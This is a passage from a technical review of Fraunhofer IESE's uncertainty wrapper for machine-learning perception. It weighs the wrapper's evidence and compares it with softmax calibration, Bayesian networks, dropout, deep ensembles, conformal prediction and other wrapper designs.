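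They did not report how many of the 34 ranges contained the true value, or test whether laboratory staff make better decisions with the estimates. They base their case for practical usefulness on three worked examples. In one, the wrapper flagged cells that the staff had probably sorted wrongly, and in another it flagged only some of the network's mistakes.

In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated one vehicle following another to study what a car or truck could gain from uncertainty estimates. The safe gap depends on how hard the leading vehicle can brake, which depends on the friction of the road. Without an estimate of that friction, the follower has to assume the highest possible value. A learned model could estimate the actual friction, but an estimate that is too low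 would make the gap dangerously short.

The researchers compared two ways of handling this risk. A "supervisor" accepts the model's value if its uncertainty is low enough and otherwise uses the worst-case value. A "margin selector" receives the uncertainty for every possible friction value and picks one that is safe enough. Each had one version with a fixed limit on acceptable uncertainty and another that relaxed the limit when a human driver was supervising.

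With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the best margin selector cut the average required gap from 14.67 to 10.36 metres, or about 29%, while the supervisors cut it by 14 to 16%. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the best margin selector cut the gap by about 13% and the supervisors by 6 to 7%. A standard wrapper supplies one uncertainty value per output, which is enough for a supervisor but not for a margin selector.

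These savings depend on uncertainty estimates that the researchers assumed. The simulation contained no trained friction model or working wrapper. It set the acceptable uncertainty at one in a million without human supervision and one in 100,000 with it. By the formula for error-free leaves, a wrapper would need about 9.2 million calibration cases in a single leaf to support the stricter limit at 99.99% confidence. Gerber and colleagues had about 400,000 for their whole tree. The study is useful for comparing designs, but it does not show whether a wrapper could produce the estimates those designs require.

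Fraunhofer IESE's *AI model with dependable uncertainty estimates* describes the one reported industrial project, in which the institute and IAV, an automotive engineering company, applied the wrapper to one of IAV's existing AI components and held workshops for IAV's staff. The institute says the approach can improve performance or availability because a system need not always assume the worst case. It gives no measurements and does not identify the component, so the project is evidence that industry is interested in the wrapper, but not that the wrapper had a benefit.

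Nearly all of this evidence comes from Fraunhofer IESE, where the wrapper originated. The blood-cell study had co-authors from a sister institute, the vehicle study had one from Bosch, and Farhad and colleagues included researchers from the universities of Mannheim and Hull. There appears to be no published test of the complete wrapper by an unconnected group, and no published application from 2025 or 2026. The wrapper appears as an example in DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning from January 2024, but this recognition is not independent. Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005* names Kläs as deputy chairman of the group that wrote the specification.

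## Comparison with Bayesian networks, ensembles and conformal prediction

Most research on the uncertainty of neural networks is about getting the estimate from the network itself. The Fraunhofer group calls this in-model estimation, as opposed to outside-model methods such as the wrapper.

### Uncertainty from inside the network

The cheapest estimate comes with every classifier. The last layer of a sign reader produces a raw number $z_c$ for each type of sign $c$, and the softmax function turns these numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

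$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network distinguishes only three signs and produces 4 for "speed limit 50", 2 for "speed limit 80" and 0 for "speed limit 30". The softmax scores are then 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%, so the network classifies the sign as "speed limit 50" with an apparent uncertainty of 13.3%.

That figure may not match the real error rate. Lightning UQ Box's *Theory Guide* warns that softmax scores are often miscalibrated, and Jöckel and colleagues explain in their blood-cell study that scores derived from training data tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides all the raw numbers by one constant, chosen on held-out data. A constant of 2 would lower the top score in the example from 86.7% to 66.5%. The scores keep their order, so the answer doesn't change. In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis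 and Trappenberg (2026) consider this a strong baseline that adds almost no overhead. They add that a calibrated network can still give wrong answers high scores when conditions change.

A Bayesian neural network replaces the fixed weights that a network normally learns with a probability distribution over weights, $p(w \mid D)$, given the training data $D$. The prediction for an input $x$ is an average over all possible weights:

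$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

If plausible weights give different predictions for an image, the average spreads over several labels and the uncertainty is high. This average is an integral that nobody can compute for a network of useful size, so developers approximate it. The common variational method doubles the number of learned values and runs the network several times per image with different sampled weights. Bayesian methods are typically hard to train and need a lot of computation, according to *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026).

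In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that needs less computation. Kläs and Sembach cite Gal's thesis from the same year. Many developers already use dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. Monte Carlo dropout continues this while the network is in use. The network processes the same image several times with different units switched off, and the spread of its outputs indicates the uncertainty. The method tends to understate uncertainty because the reduced networks are all close variants of one trained network.

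A deep ensemble consists of several networks, usually five, that developers train separately from different random starting points. If the five give "speed limit 50" scores of 95%, 90%, 60%, 40% and 30% for a sign in glare, the average is 63%, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 37%, even though two of the networks were confident. Gillis and Trappenberg call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, and say they outperform the Bayesian approximations because separately trained networks arrive at different solutions. This advantage shrinks once developers calibrate the individual networks.

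Five networks need five times the computing power and memory of one, which is a lot for a car. *You can have your ensemble and run it too* (2023) describes a way to avoid the extra computation. A car takes many images of each sign, so it can run a different member of the ensemble on each image and combine the answers, though it still has to store all five networks.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Work per image |
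|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | The last layer's scores | One run |
| Variational Bayesian network | Special training, twice as many learned values | One run per sample of the weights |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Training with dropout | Several runs |
| Deep ensemble | Several separate trainings, usually five | One run of each network |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Only its outputs | One run, plus the factors and a path through the tree |

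The wrapper is cheap to run, but it needs sensors or detectors for its factors and thousands of labelled calibration images.

### The case for a separate estimator

Kläs argued in 2018 that the inputs useful for predicting a model's errors often differ from those useful for predicting the answer. Knowing that a picture has a low resolution doesn't help a network recognise the object in it, but it is a reason to trust the answer less. Many training methods discard such information because it doesn't improve the answers. A separate estimator can use it, along with signals that the network never receives.

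GPS is the clearest example. In the New York case on the poster by Kläs and Jöckel, the classifier outputs "speed limit 50". American signs give speeds in miles per hour, so a car that treated the output as kilometres per hour would drive at about 60% of the actual limit, even if the network had read the digits perfectly and with a high softmax score.

The argument about discarded information is weaker for neural networks than it seems, because developers could feed the rain reading into the network along with the image. They usually train classifiers with a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities as well as correct labels, so training would favour lower scores in the rain. However, a large network may label nearly all its training images correctly, wet or dry, which leaves few errors from which it could learn the effect of rain. The wrapper's bounds come from images that the network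 did not train on, where it makes more mistakes.

Another argument for the wrapper is that experts can read its decision tree, whereas a softmax score offers nothing comparable to inspect. If the tree gives a lower uncertainty for heavy rain than for drizzle, an engineer can look for a fault in the sensor or the data.

The wrapper's bounds also have a confidence level, whereas deep ensembles give no probabilistic guarantee, as Jöckel and colleagues note in their 2023 comparison with conformal prediction. But an engineer could also sort calibration images into ten bands by softmax score, count the errors in each band and apply the same binomial formula to get a bound for each band at 99.99% confidence. The guarantee comes from counting errors on fresh images, and it holds for any grouping fixed beforehand. Finding the information that best separates risky images from safe ones matters more.

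### The case for looking at the image

In-model methods work from the image itself, so they can respond to problems that nobody anticipated. If a car photographs two signs in the same drizzle and a branch covers half of one, both images can reach the same leaf of the wrapper's decision tree. The wrapper then gives both the same uncertainty bound, while the softmax score would probably be lower for the covered sign.

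The wrapper's results suggest that hand-picked factors miss a lot. On the traffic-sign images of Groß and colleagues, the tree's resolution was only 10% of the variance. The 2012 sign reader by Cireşan and colleagues, effectively an ensemble, used no such factors, but its confidence was clearly informative, since more than half of its errors were among the 1% of images with the lowest confidence. The images in the two studies were too different for a direct comparison.

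Learning to predict a classifier's errors is not enough by itself to give good uncertainty estimates. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) ranks nine methods by Brier score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Deep ensembles scored best, followed by dropout and then an ordinary network. A method that learns to predict whether the classifier is correct came last. Of the methods compared, it is the most similar to the wrapper's tree, but it had no outside information to use because ImageNet has no rain-sensor readings or GPS positions.

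The two approaches can be combined, because a wrapper can use an in-model score as another quality factor. Jöckel and colleagues did something similar with blood cells. Their wrapper for lymphocytes had a better Brier score when it also used the network's prediction (0.00286, compared with 0.00311).

A softmax score could also help with the problem of stickers on signs, even if the engineers never thought of stickers. In the earlier example, a leaf with 60 errors in 50,000 images had a bound of about 0.19%. Suppose the tree now splits this leaf by softmax score, and the 1,000 images with the lowest scores contain 45 of the errors. At 99.99% confidence, the exact formula gives a bound of about 7.5% for those images and about 0.07% for the other 49,000.

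However, the tree becomes harder to interpret. An expert can easily read the question "Is the score below 0.9?" but can't learn from it why an image is risky. The wrapper would also no longer work with a supplier's model that outputs only a label.

### The 2021 comparison on traffic signs

In *Could We Relieve AI/ML Models of the Responsibility of Providing Dependable Uncertainty Estimates?*, their paper for the safety conference SAFECOMP (dblp, *40th SAFECOMP 2021*, 2021), Jöckel and Kläs compared the wrapper with softmax scores and deep ensembles on traffic-sign recognition. The wrapper's Brier score was slightly worse.

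The Brier score doesn't settle which estimate is safer, because it penalizes the wrapper for deliberately overestimating uncertainty. But this safety margin probably worsens the score only slightly. In later data from Groß and colleagues, unreliability made up only 1.4% of the basic wrapper's Brier score. If the 2021 wrapper was similar, its score more likely suffered because its factors could not separate the images as finely as a network that processes the pixels. A safety engineer might still accept a slightly worse score in return for a bound that an inspector can trace to a group of test cases.

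### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also works on top of an existing model and offers a statistical guarantee, but it returns a set of possible answers. The developer chooses a rate, such as 95%, and the sets contain the right answer at least that often.

A common version of conformal prediction starts with, say, 999 calibration images that the network did not train on. The developer calculates an error score for each image, for instance 1 minus the softmax score of the correct label, and takes the 950th smallest value as the threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, the set for a new image includes every label with a softmax score of at least 10%. The image with scores of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% would get the set "speed limit 50 or 80", and a cautious car would drive at 50.

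The method works because the new image is statistically interchangeable with the calibration images. Its value is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 950. This guarantee holds even if the network is poorly calibrated, although its sets may then be large.

A 95% guarantee for sets still allows single answers to be wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose 400 of 1,000 images get a set with one label and the other 600 get larger sets. The guarantee allows about 50 sets without the right answer. If all 50 are single-label sets, 12.5% of the single labels are wrong. The wrapper bounds the error rate of single answers directly, for each leaf.

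The conformal guarantee also averages over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The wrapper's confidence level limits how often a calibration set produces a bound that is too low, which requires far more data. For prediction sets that miss the right answer at most 0.2% of the time, the conformal method needs at least 499 calibration images, while a wrapper leaf needs 4,600 error-free images for the same limit at 99.99% confidence.

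Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the conformal coverage guarantee holds on average over all inputs, not within each subgroup. If 10% of images are taken in wet weather, a method could reach 95% coverage overall with 97% in dry weather and 77% in wet weather. Overall coverage would then fall below 95% in a rainier year.

In 2023, Jöckel and colleagues compared the wrapper, conformal prediction and an in-model baseline, and added a method that combines the wrapper with conformal prediction. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, which conformal prediction is not designed to produce. For prediction sets, the combined method was best at adapting the size of the set to the difficulty of the case and at maintaining coverage within subgroups.

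The second result makes sense because a tree lets conformal prediction treat different conditions separately. One simple way to do this is to calculate a separate conformal threshold in each leaf. The wet leaves would then get a looser threshold and larger sets, which would raise their coverage to 95%, and a rainier year would affect overall coverage less. However, each leaf would need enough calibration images of its own, as in the basic wrapper.

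### Earlier error models and other wrappers

Earlier researchers had also modeled a model's errors separately. Kläs and Sembach cite a 2006 paper by Shrestha and Solomatine on estimating prediction intervals, which are ranges likely to contain the true value of a forecast quantity such as a river's flow. Kläs describes the paper's technique as one that developers can apply on top of many existing models, using clustering or decision trees together with linear regression. He also credits Shrestha and Solomatine's 2009 paper with the idea of using one model to predict the outcome and another to estimate its uncertainty.

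The separate error model and the grouping of similar cases therefore predate the wrapper by more than a decade. Kläs and Sembach added the dependable bound for each output and combined it with the scope probability.

Other researchers have used "wrapper" for quite different methods. *Dirichlet Uncertainty Wrappers for Actionable Algorithm Accuracy Accountability and Auditability* (Mena, Pujol and Vitrià, 2020) describes a wrapper for a company that buys access to a text classifier but cannot look inside it. The classifier returns a list of label probabilities, $y$. The wrapper treats this list as the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over such lists, with parameters $\alpha = \beta y$. A small neural network takes the same text as input and outputs $\beta$, which controls the spread. For a label probability of 50%, the standard deviation is about 20 percentage points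 when $\beta$ is 5 and about 11 when $\beta$ is 20.

The wrapper draws samples from this distribution and turns them into an uncertainty score, so that the company can reject the most doubtful answers. One version of the score is how often the samples disagree about the most likely label. Another is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged samples. By the formula, that average approaches the original $y$ for any $\beta$ as the number of samples grows, so with many samples the second score should add almost no information to the classifier's own probabilities. Neither version is an upper bound on the chance of error.

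In *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) built SPROUT, a wrapper that withholds a classifier's answer if it predicts that the answer is wrong. They reason that the surrounding system can handle a missing answer more easily than a wrong one. SPROUT combines up to nine uncertainty measures, such as the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, agreement with other classifiers and the answers for similar inputs.

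Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of inputs, and SPROUT withholds 8% of all answers, half of them wrong. Wrong answers then get through on only 1% of inputs, but SPROUT also withholds correct answers on 4%. Zoppi and colleagues report that SPROUT detects a large share of errors and, in some cases, all of them. But because SPROUT only accepts or rejects each answer, the trade-off between missed errors and lost correct answers is fixed in advance, whereas a car with a numerical bound on uncertainty can require more certainty at a junction than on an empty road.

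### The wrapper's place in current research

Two overviews from 2026 omit the uncertainty wrapper from their main method comparisons. Gillis and Trappenberg organise their survey around five families of Bayesian, ensemble and single-network methods, and treat conformal prediction and calibration as complementary tools. They deliberately limit the survey's scope, so the omission is weak evidence about the wrapper's quality.

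The omission of uncertainty wrappers from the software toolkit *probly* is more telling, because Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) set out to cover all major ways of representing uncertainty. They list probability distributions, sets of distributions and conformal prediction sets. In their ImageNet benchmark, an ordinary single network was highly competitive with the more elaborate methods at setting aside images that a classifier was likely to get wrong. But deep ensembles were clearly better than a single network at recognising images unlike the training data.

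These results suggest that a plain softmax score would be a sensible first choice of in-model factor for a wrapper, while an ensemble might be worth the extra computation as a scope check. The results don't show how the wrapper itself would perform. Standard image collections have no rain readings or GPS positions, so benchmarks built on them cannot test the wrapper's main advantage. A fair test would need images with matching sensor records.
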